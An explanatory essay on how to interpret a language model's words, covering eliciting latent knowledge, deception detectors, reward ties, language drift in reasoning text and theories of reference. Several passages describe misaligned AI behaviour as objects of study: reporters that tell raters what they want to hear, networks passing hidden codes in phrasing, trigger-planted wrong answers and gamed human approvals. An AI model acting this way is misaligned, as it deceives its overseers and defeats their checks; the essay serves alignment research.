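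But even perfect labels don't break the tie, so Christiano and colleagues ask whether different examples could. One plan is for a person to operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, so misses it. Since the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, still gets it right, but will fail if the AI system later exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows.

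The same thing can happen with the door. The company could freeze the camera on purpose another hundred times and send an inspector to try the handle. If the model's answers agreed with the inspector's, this would rule out "looks locked to the rater" but not "would seem locked to someone who tried the handle", which differs from "locked" when the door is unlocked but jammed. Each improved check eliminates one rival and leaves another that fits the new results.

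Christiano and colleagues also consider using AI assistants to extend what people understand. They object that training a network to predict something may take far less computation than getting people to understand it. People could instead adopt whatever picture of the world predicts best, but that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". They compare this to aliens giving us the code for a simulation we live in. They suspect that the true match between the code and familiar objects could seem obvious once somebody found it. They want an account of how anyone would recognise that a match was correct, but they do not have one.

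Some tests don't need correct labels, because they compare a reporter's answers with one another. Suppose an innocent-looking action in fact helps to corrupt the camera. When the system takes this action, the predictor gives a 49% chance that the camera will show a false picture and, independently, a 1% chance that the system will stop the thief. The diamond therefore looks safe about half the time. The people think both explanations are rare and equally likely. The human simulator has to explain all the reassuring videos in their terms, so it reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in about 25%, but almost never both. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator's answers don't show this pattern, so trainers could penalise reporters whose answers do. Christiano and colleagues think a bad reporter could learn to fake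 the right pattern, though this would take more computation.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited other people to propose solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and groups most of them by the counterexamples they face. One group starts from two possible worlds that produce identical video, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answers for both worlds, while the direct translator gives different ones. Trainers might therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a bad reporter could earn that reward by using the state to choose at random among the stories that fit the video.

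These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject any method that fails in even one imaginable case, because they want a method that would still work for systems much more capable than people. They say it is not obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce, and that direct translation may be the most natural way to answer. The result might depend, for instance, on which reporter is simpler.

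### Any interpretation that makes the answers true

We can describe the trainers' problem more generally using the logician's notion of a model, which is an interpretation that makes every sentence in a set true. This sense of "model" is unrelated to language models. Here the sentences are the people's answers, and their words can refer to the predictor's internal states. Training searches for any assignment of states to words that makes the answers true. The intended assignment links "diamond" to whatever represents diamonds, but a scrambled one might link it to whatever represents eggs and change other links to compensate.

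Ensuring that the reporter translates honestly would not solve this problem. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians know procedures for building one. So a reporter with enough internal states could predict what a person would say, then construct an interpretation that made it true. Every sentence it reported as true would be true on that interpretation, but people would learn no more from it than from the human simulator.

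More answers would eliminate many scrambled assignments, because accidental patterns in the predictor's states tend to break down as cases accumulate. But an assignment with exactly the same structure as the intended one would survive, as the doormat did. Mistaken answers add another problem, because an assignment that makes the raters' 8 false answers true satisfies more of the sentences than the intended one does. The trainers need answers that are true on the intended interpretation, and they won't find that interpretation by searching for any interpretation that makes the answers true.

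### False belief, dishonesty or deviant meaning

The 8 answers about the unlocked door don't necessarily count against the intended interpretation. Suppose the lock's record was correct each time, and the model still printed "The door is locked". It might have meant that the door was locked and falsely believed it, because its training had led it to rely on pictures more than records. It might have meant that the door was locked, correctly believed that it was unlocked, and printed the answer that raters prefer. Or it might have used "locked" to mean "looks locked to the rater", and truthfully reported how the door looked.

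Interpreting a speaker is difficult because their beliefs and meanings have to be worked out together. An interpreter can't tell what a speaker believes from a sentence they accept without knowing what the sentence means, and can't tell what it means from the circumstances in which they accept it without knowing what they believe about those circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought that linguistic meaning and mental content depend on each other, so neither can explain the other by itself. Grice, by contrast, gave priority to mental content, and Wilfrid Sellars to language.

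The interpreter's own beliefs also matter. *ELK Thought Dump* points out that Alice judges whether Bob's beliefs are true by comparing them with her own, so if she is mistaken, her judgement may be too. A rater who trusts the frozen camera will count the model's 8 answers as true on the intended interpretation and see nothing to explain.

An interpreter can help separate the two interpretations by telling the model that the camera had frozen and that the lock's record was right. If the model had a false belief, it should now answer "unlocked". If it uses "locked" to mean "looks locked to the rater", it should still answer "locked", because the rater's picture has not changed. The interpreter could also ask whether a door can be unlocked while the rater's picture shows it locked. A "yes" would count against the "looks locked to the rater" interpretation, on which the correct answer is "no".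 Someone could still keep that interpretation by reinterpreting "shows" as well, much as Quine's imaginary translator reinterpreted "is the same as".

Dishonesty is harder to test this way, because a model that is hiding something could answer each further question in a way that supports its earlier answers.

### Why it is hard to label an answer deceptive

Researchers want to build a deception detector, a method for telling when an AI system is being deceptive even if its behaviour does not give it away. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet test one properly. A test requires examples that people can confidently label as honest or deceptive. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, so whether an output is strategically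 deceptive depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

One uncertainty is whether the behaviour is a strategy or a reflex. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out, then plays in the garden. Its owner forms a false belief, but the dog may have learned only that whining leads to the garden. If it goes on whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit. Researchers have also trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues think the model is probably just producing a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. The 8 answers about the door could likewise come from a trained habit of repeating what the picture shows.

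Even a planted error of this kind is open to interpretation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations could usually still recover the correct answer. This suggests the training did not erase the information, but it does not show that the models were lying. Smith and colleagues note that such training might instead lead a model to believe the trigger changes which answer is right.

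Role-play is another source of uncertainty, since an actor who says false things on stage is not trying to deceive the audience. In one prompt from a test called MASK, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The agent alone knows of a security breach when the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, but also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if writing a story. This answer would count as dishonest under MASK's rules. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such a prompt was most likely to have, it often answered AI researcher or engineer.

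A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a false answer may be sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. When Gemini was playing characters from MASK, it almost always dropped them and identified itself as Gemini once told to stop role-playing. Prompts that told it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect as the original prompt. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, it would be a mistake to label its answers as lies because it had called itself Gemini in other conversations.

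These labels are even less certain for newer models, which are harder to convince that a scenario is real. A model that thinks the door is imaginary may say it is locked without trying to mislead anyone about a real one. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter the MASK prompts in real use, and the larger, newer ones generally found most of the prompts unconvincing, though the question itself may have made the models more suspicious.

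Smith and colleagues trace all these difficulties to a general problem about explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. An observer who knows any two of the three (a creature's beliefs, its desires and its actions) can often infer the third. For example, if a hungry animal walks past food, the observer can infer that it did not notice the food. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so an observer has to infer its beliefs and desires together. An animal or a person may do something that conflicts with what they have led others to believe, but in ordinary conversation a language model's only actions are the sentences whose honesty is in question.

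The company could therefore let the model send a guard to the office whenever the door needs locking. If the model prints "The door is locked" and sends a guard, the false-belief explanation becomes much less likely. The model could still be lying or truthfully reporting that the door looked locked, so the interpreter still needs to ask what a door can be while the picture shows it locked. Smith and colleagues think that studying models that take real actions may help, but warn that such behaviour introduces more possible explanations. A model's written reasoning can also settle some cases, if it includes a plan to deceive. The absence of such a plan proves little, because models do not always write down what leads to their answers.

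Better tests might still leave some questions unanswered. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. In their example, someone arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. The person might believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or merely somewhere in the house. Several of these attributions may predict the same behaviour, and there may be no deeper fact about which is right. Smith and colleagues compare this to Quine's indeterminacy of translation. There can still be a difference between a lie and an honest mistake, since the two usually lead to different behaviour in some circumstances.

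### Whether dispositions settle meaning

A thousand answers are a tiny fraction of those the model would give to all possible questions. Dispositionalism is the view that facts about what speakers would do settle what they mean. On a simple version, someone means cat by "cat" because they are disposed to apply the word to cats, and means addition by "+" because they are disposed to answer with the sum. A language model's dispositions are unusually easy to study because engineers can rerun the same network with one detail of the prompt changed, whereas nobody can return a person to how they were before the first question.

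Kripke objected that dispositions are finite, so they cannot rule out a version of quus that differs from addition only for numbers too large for a person to work with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions extend to situations that will never arise. A glass is disposed to break if struck near the star Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Likewise, a person might be disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers if repeating the procedure they use for small numbers would produce it.

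Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could reach Alpha Centauri without changing its physical nature, but a person who added such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain they could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that they have the potential to become world champion. A second problem with Blackburn's reply is that using a procedure is already following a rule, so a dispositionalist can't assume that the person is using the procedure for addition when trying to explain what makes this true.

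The objection from finitude matters less for the door than for arithmetic. If an interpretation of "locked" differed from the intended one only in situations too complicated to describe to the model, the difference would never cause the model to mislead anyone. Kripke's objection from error is more serious. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to "19 + 19". We want to say that they mean addition and have made a mistake. But if their dispositions settle what they mean, they are using "+" for a different function, and 28 is correct. By the same reasoning, a model disposed to print "locked" whenever the rater's picture shows a locked door means "looks locked to the rater", and all 8 of its answers were true. An interpreter who accepted this could never conclude that the model had made a systematic error.

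Jared Warren tries to meet the objection by counting only the answers people would give in normal situations, when they are clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. He also requires the proportion of answers other than the sum to shrink towards zero as the number of questions grows. According to the encyclopedia, this may not exclude enough. Even a clear-headed person could mean some quus-like function and give the sum by mistake. It is hard to see how a description of normal situations could rule this out for every such function without mentioning what the person means.

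An interpreter who sets aside the frozen camera as abnormal faces the same difficulty, because a frozen camera is a fault only if the model's answers are about the door rather than how the door looks to the rater. Excluding the 20 failures also returns the interpretations to a tie at 980.

A dispositionalist could also consider how the model responds to correction. If it withdraws the 8 answers when told that the camera had frozen, that is some evidence that they were mistakes about the door. The evidence is weaker if the model would withdraw correct answers too. Some models withdraw any answer that a user objects to, so the interpreter should also challenge a sample of the 980 correct answers and check that the model stands by them.

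## What reward fixes and what it leaves open

Post-training assigns scores, called rewards, to the text a model produces. If two interpretations of the model's words would lead it to produce the same text, the rewards cannot favour either. Rewards select one interpretation over another only when the two lead to different scores, as in the 8 cases where raters mistook an unlocked door for a locked one.

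When people score a model's answers, they read them as English, which rules out many rival interpretations. A model that swapped "yes" and "no" would soon lose reward. But developers now often use a program that checks only the final answer, so nobody has to read the text that leads up to it.

### Codes that earn full reward

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a signalling game. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players get a reward of 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 if not.

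Suppose the states are rain, snow and sun, and the signals are A, B and C. The players earn full reward if the sender uses A for rain, B for snow and C for sun, and the receiver responds accordingly. They earn just as much if they both switch to B for rain and A for snow. The sender can use any of the three signals for rain, either of the remaining two for snow, and the last one for sun, so 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 codes earn full reward. With n states and n signals there are n! such codes, or 3,628,800 when n is 10.

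Reward explains why the players settle on a code, but not why they settle on one code rather than another. Someone who watched them play could find out which code they were using, so this is a case of underdetermination. A permuted interpretation is different because it would fit every round anyone could watch.

If the receiver's code is fixed in advance, only one of the sender's six codes earns full reward, which breaks the tie. A human rater who reads English is a receiver of this kind. When two networks learn together, both can change, so the six codes tie again.

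This freedom was a problem for some of the proposals that the Alignment Research Center received in 2022. They would reward a reporter, the network that answers people's questions, whenever its answers helped a second AI system with a task. But the reporter could pass information to the second system by varying its phrasing. It could also adopt an arbitrary convention for answering questions that people were unsure about, and the second system would learn it. Some proposals tried to prevent this by removing differences in phrasing and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The Center thought this would make a hidden code much harder to compute, and gave those proposals prizes. But it could still imagine a code hidden in answers about unrelated matters, such as events on the dark side of the moon.

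### How a penalty for drifting breaks the tie

Developers can break such ties by penalising a model for drifting from the model they started with. Training then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the new model sends signal s with probability p(s), and the starting model sends it with probability q(s), then

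KL = the sum, over all signals s, of p(s) × ln(p(s) / q(s))

The divergence is zero if the new model sends each signal as often as the starting model did, and large if it often sends signals that the starting model rarely sent.

Take a game with two states, a rabbit or a cat in view, and two signals, "rabbit" and "cat". The starting model has learned from English text, and in each state it uses the English word with probability 0.9 and the other word with probability 0.1. Let β be 0.1. A model that always uses the English word has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), and one that always uses the other word has a divergence of ln(1/0.1). If the receiver has learned to match whichever code the sender uses, the scores are:

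| Code | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0.105 | 0.99 |
| Reversed | 1 | 2.303 | 0.77 |

The English code now scores 0.22 higher than the reversed code, entirely because the starting model already favoured it. If the starting model had used each word half the time, both codes would score 0.93 and remain tied. If the reversed code had some advantage worth more than 0.22 in reward, it would score higher despite the penalty. With β at 0.01, an advantage of just over 0.02 would be enough. Some developers omit the penalty. For example, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a training run with β set to zero.

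Even a strong penalty preserves only the way the starting model used English, because it compares the probabilities of strings. The probability of printing "rabbit" when a rabbit is in view is the same whether the word refers to rabbits or, on a permuted interpretation, to something else. The score is 0.99 on both interpretations. Anything that favours the intended one must come from another source, such as the training text. Some philosophers argue that reward can also provide such a source by giving a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world.

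### Two translation networks that drifted from English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured what happens when two networks can change their shared code together. One network translated French into English, and the other translated that English into German. Both had already learned to translate from transcripts of talks. Lee and colleagues then trained them jointly on photo captions, rewarding the first network according to the probability the second assigned to the correct German caption. The reward didn't require the messages between them to remain English.

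The researchers evaluated the English and the German with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. In some runs they also rewarded the first network for fluency, using a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. In others they added a third reward, from a network that scored how well the English message fitted the photograph.

| Training | BLEU of English message | BLEU of final German |
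|---|---|---|
| No joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Fluency reward added | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Fluency and photograph rewards added | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training with only the German reward improved the German by 8 points and worsened the English by 15. Most of the German improvement did not depend on the drift in the English, since training only the second network improved the German by 6 points and left the English unchanged.

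The fluency reward recovered much of the English, but it is a weaker safeguard than the penalty in the rabbit example because it doesn't depend on what the message is about. "Rabbit" and "cat" are both good English, so a reversed code would lose almost none of this reward. Lee and colleagues imagine a network that reports two elephants and a lion by sending "democracy is a political system". The photograph reward does depend on what the message is about. It raised the BLEU score for the English by only about 2 points, but BLEU counts matching words, so a message with a single wrong noun loses little.

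The human English captions contained "child" in 35 of the examples Lee and colleagues checked, and in 15 of those one of the networks wrote "punk" instead. For a French caption about a child sitting on a rock, it sent "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second network still produced the correct German. Nothing in the training data associated "punk" with children, so the networks must have acquired this use during joint training. Lee and colleagues found no such swaps in the runs with all three rewards.

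The deviant interpretation is the better one here. The message was about a punk by the conventions of English, but that reading would make the correct German a coincidence. Ordinary behavioural evidence was enough to find the new meaning, because Lee and colleagues could compare the message with both the French and the German.

### Reasoning text that only the model reads

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward only the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare such a model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds, and each time can read the board and add one word. The words need to be useful to that person, but an onlooker might misread them. In Lewis's terms, the model is both sender and receiver, so it could in principle use any code that its later steps can decode.

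Levy and colleagues describe a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), working out each one from a written list of the earlier ones. Another program could add 10 to each number it writes down, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it uses a number in a calculation or reports an answer. Both programs report 42, so both would earn the same reward for correct answers. Levy and colleagues suggest that a model's "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise encode something unrelated to reconsidering. Their example shows that this is possible, but not that training leads to it.

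Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested how much the content of reasoning text matters. They trained networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each maze came with a trace, which listed the squares a standard search procedure had examined, followed by the correct path. For other networks, they swapped the traces so that each maze had a trace from an unrelated maze. A program then replayed the traces the trained networks wrote and rejected any with an illegal step.

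Networks trained on the correct traces solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type. Those trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, although none of the traces they produced were valid. A network trained on paths without traces solved 10.0%. On a second type of maze, which could contain loops, networks trained on the correct traces solved 56.2% and those trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%.

Valmeekam and colleagues then rewarded the networks for correct paths, whether or not the traces were valid. For the network trained on looped mazes with the right traces, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 97% or 98% as the network improved.

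The swapped traces were false as descriptions of the maze in question. This does not show that the networks used the notation with a new meaning, because the traces may have carried no information about the maze and only given the networks more steps in which to compute.

### When the content of the reasoning matters

A follow-up, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), found a task where irrelevant traces were much less useful. The task was solving artificial word problems, for which a program can check every step of the reasoning. Small networks trained on swapped traces correctly answered nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 20% of those with fifteen, compared with 98.8% for a network trained on the right traces. On problems longer than any in training, the networks trained on swapped traces did little better than a program that always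 answers zero. Networks apparently need useful traces to solve long problems, but not short ones.

Even the network trained only on valid traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace. More than half of these traces contained no error of form or arithmetic, and failed only because some step used the wrong quantities. Puduppully and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a problem in which each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. The correct trace counts a manatee's organs by adding its salivary glands to its other organs. A trace that adds the number of manatees in the marsh instead of the number of glands gets the same total, so a reward for the answer cannot distinguish the two traces, much as a database of real animals cannot distinguish hearts from kidneys. The reward could distinguish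 them if the problem had different numbers of manatees and glands.

An invalid trace can still mean roughly what it appears to mean. When Puduppully and colleagues lightly scrambled the words in the training traces, the network answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, slightly more than the 58.0% for clean traces, though none of its traces passed the validity check. A sentence with two words out of order fails a strict check but can still contain the right numbers, which may be most of what a model needs. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from models' worked solutions had little effect on their performance.

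Other experiments suggest that models use reasoning text largely as English. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints inserted into the reasoning of three openly available models changed their answers. If a hint in ordinary English changes the answer in the way an English reader would expect, that is evidence against a private code, at least for the words in the hint.

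Pretrained models also have trouble using familiar words in new ways. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests of QwQ-32B on a block-stacking puzzle with renamed actions. The model's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the names, and was lowest when they suggested another familiar activity, such as planting and harvesting. The words' ordinary associations still affected the model, even though the puzzle used the words differently. A model that starts from English is therefore unlikely to adopt a code like the shifted Catalan numbers unless something in training favours it.

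### Odd wording in reasoning models

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask when such a change might happen. They define language drift as the KL divergence from human text to the model's text, the opposite direction from the penalty above. This drift is large when the model has almost stopped writing things that people often write. They prove that rewarding only correct answers sets no upper limit on drift, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed collection of text does.

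Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift limits how much reward a model can earn, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable will reduce performance. This doesn't follow, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. If people sometimes give a wrong answer and the model's probability of giving it shrinks towards zero, drift grows without limit, even if every word of the reasoning keeps its usual meaning. They acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on a task most people fail, a model that kept typical human reasoning but answered correctly would attach right answers to wrong reasoning, so the reasoning would no longer mean what it used to. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English, which people rarely manage on such a task.

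Sullivan and Koller's experiment gives more direct evidence. They trained each of three small models on school maths problems ten times, five with reward for correct answers and five by imitating worked solutions. Other models then read the beginning of the reasoning, without the question, and tried to guess the answer it was leading to. On a summary measure that is negative when rewarded reasoning was harder to follow than imitated reasoning, Llama scored −0.24, Gemma −0.17 and Qwen 0.02. Sullivan and Koller think that drift occurs when a model has to discover a new way of solving problems. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. For both Llama and Gemma, models from separate rewarded runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning than models from separate imitation runs, as one would expect if each rewarded run had drifted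 towards a different code.

Muddled reasoning is also hard to follow, and the rewarded Llama and Gemma models solved only 23% and 12% of the problems. Sullivan and Koller got similar results when they compared models of similar accuracy, which makes muddle a less likely explanation. In one of their examples, a model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. They describe this as a change in what the model's terms refer to, but it could equally be a mistake made in ordinary English. An interpreter would need to check whether the model makes the same substitution consistently and reaches correct answers that way, as the translation network did with "punk".

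There are similar reports about much larger models. OpenAI found that some words in a model's written reasoning came to refer to different things during reward training. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. A reader can learn this usage the way they learn the jargon of a new workplace. "Disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", from OpenAI's model o3, is harder to interpret. A contributor to the discussion in *The unintelligibility is ours* suspects that it is mere drift, since repeating a word would serve no purpose in a more efficient code.

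Some of the evidence for unreadable reasoning did not replicate. A 2025 paper by Jose reported that DeepSeek's model R1 often wrote gibberish while reasoning. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment with R1 hosted by a different company. The proportion of very hard-to-read reasoning fell from 20% to zero, and the model answered slightly more questions correctly. The original host had probably set the model up badly. Jose accepted that the evidence in the 2025 paper did not support some of its claims.

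Developers can reward a model for keeping to one language, but the evidence is mixed on whether this worsens its performance. DeepSeek found that such a reward made R1's reasoning more readable but its performance worse. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites an experiment on a smaller model in which rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency restored it with no loss of accuracy. A model that keeps to one language may still change what its words mean, and a bilingual person can switch languages without changing what any word means.

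### What raters thought they were scoring

When people score a model's behaviour, their scores also need interpreting. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and approved when it appeared to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré suggest working out what the raters believed the hand was doing, so that their approval counts in favour of grasping the ball rather than holding a hand in front of it.

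In one model, a rater cares about certain features of an outcome and gives each a weight, positive or negative. The rater's score is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present. The outcome's true value is the sum of the weights of the features that are actually present. Trainers who know the scores and the beliefs can try to solve for the weights.

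One of their examples concerns computer code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The rater gives these the weights v, e, s and d. The table shows what the rater believes about four pieces of code.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | e + d |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | s + d |
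| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3e + 2d |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | d |

Code D contains a vulnerability that the rater missed. The trainers can work out d from the score for D, and then e and s from the scores for A and B. But v appears in none of the scores. The rater may hate vulnerabilities, but the feedback would fit equally well if the rater liked them, and a model trained on that reading would be rewarded for insecure code.

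If the rater spots a vulnerability in a fifth piece of code and scores it v + d, the trainers can work out v and correct the score for D from d to v + d, even though the rater never noticed the flaw in D. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the feedback determines the value of every outcome if and only if every change to the weights that leaves all the scores the same also leaves all the true values the same.

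All this requires knowing what the rater believes, which is the problem Davidson described for interpreters of speech. Scores alone cannot reveal those beliefs. Lang and Forré point out that any set of scores fits an account of the rater's beliefs with a single feature, "goodness", which the rater believes to be present to exactly the degree that the score indicates. This account is useless because trainers could apply it only if they already knew how good each outcome really is. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large AI models to build a belief model flexible enough to include the rater's real one, but they have not tested the idea.

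If it worked, trainers could treat the 8 mistaken approvals of "locked" as approval for calling a locked door locked, and the interpretation "looks locked to the rater" would lose its advantage.

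## What the conventions of the training text contribute

Reward cannot distinguish between two interpretations that lead a model to print the same text, but the training text might, because people wrote most of it and their words already referred to things. Several philosophers argue that a model's words refer to whatever those people were referring to. If these philosophers are right, "rabbit" in a model's output refers to rabbits, even though an interpretation that systematically swaps what the words refer to would also fit everything the model prints.

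### How Luke can refer to Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student called Luke who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts a friend "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. But nothing Luke knows singles out Peano. His one substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel, and he could not tell the two men apart. He can refer to Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, their trail would refer to nobody, because the ants have no such link to Peano.

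Luke's case supports externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam's best-known argument for it concerns Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both believed the same things about what they called "water", but the word referred to H2O here and to XYZ there. Putnam also pointed out that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". They use the word with whatever meaning it has for people who know about trees, which is a form of deference.

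Mandelkern and Linzen use these examples to answer a common argument that models cannot refer because they receive only strings of symbols, and the form of a symbol does not determine what it stands for. They reply that the strings have histories, which can determine a word's reference even if its user doesn't know them. A model trained on Luke's sentence could therefore print the same falsehood about Peano, if the model counts as part of the community that uses the name. They leave open whether it does. In their last example, a boy called Izzy grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English entirely from a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is a person with thoughts, so the example shows only that isolation from the world need not prevent reference.

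### Ways for a model to inherit meaning

Externalists disagree about how reference gets from the training text into the output. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch starts from Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name and pass it on, and someone far along the chain can refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them. Kripke added that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same individual as the person they heard it from, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not joined the existing chain.

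Koch assumes that language models have no intentions. In people, the intention to use a name as others do serves to keep later uses of the name in line with earlier ones. People mostly use names automatically, so Koch thinks it is enough that they intended to follow others when they learned the name and have not since decided to use it differently. Pretraining can also keep a model's use of words in line with earlier use, because it adjusts the network to use each word as the writers of the training text did.

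Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare models to photocopiers. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. It also refers to him in a photocopy of the page, even one made by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's meaning basic and the photocopy's derivative.

Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that copies single words from a text at random. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the string as a whole would mean nothing, because the word order would be accidental. Another program replaces the names in an existing sentence. If it produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence is new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure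 of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think language models preserve intelligibility in a similar way. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. Preserving grammar would not be enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but unintelligible.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) thinks that models can use words meaningfully in their own right, not just as copies. He doubts that pretraining gives a network meaningful mental states, but argues that taking part in an existing language is less demanding. The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly and add information about it, from consumers, who only use the information. Everyone alive today is a consumer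 of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every name, dependent on people but still real users of the language. He also draws on Ruth Millikan's view that a word has its meaning because earlier uses of it did something useful for speakers and hearers, which is why people keep reproducing it. A model's output, unlike the ants' trail, is a reproduction, because training makes the network sensitive to the circumstances in which people have used the word.

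Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, rejects Koch's appeal to chains because training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which. A researcher could likewise count the occurrences of "and" in Kant without caring about his arguments. Wheeler thinks that ChatGPT's sentences are true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers, just as a thermostat's display can be true because someone designed it to show the temperature. On this view, if a duplicate of the network arose by accident, its outputs would be neither true nor false.

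The comparison with counting is misleading because the network ends up using "and" in new sentences, as Kant did, and the researcher does not. Wheeler also agrees with Koch that the meaning of a model's output depends on people having written the training text intentionally. Lederman and Mahowald point out an odd consequence of relying on designers to fix meaning. If two teams built identical networks, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to run a chatbot, only the second network could produce meaningful text.

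### English*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If they had written exactly the same text, training would plausibly produce the same weights, the adjustable numbers that define the network. The trained model would then answer every prompt the same way.

Twin Earth shows how two communities could write the same texts but mean different things by them. Before modern chemistry, a library on Twin Earth could have matched one on Earth exactly. Networks trained on the two libraries with the same random choices would be identical. Permuted interpretations supply more extreme versions of English*, since they leave the truth value of every sentence unchanged. But some fact about the speakers of such a language would have to make it the one they spoke, and we can't learn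 from the permutation alone what that fact could be.

The weights alone do not fix what a model's words refer to. Someone who received the weights without knowing which planet they came from could run the network on any prompt and inspect every activation, and still not find out whether "water" referred to H2O or XYZ.

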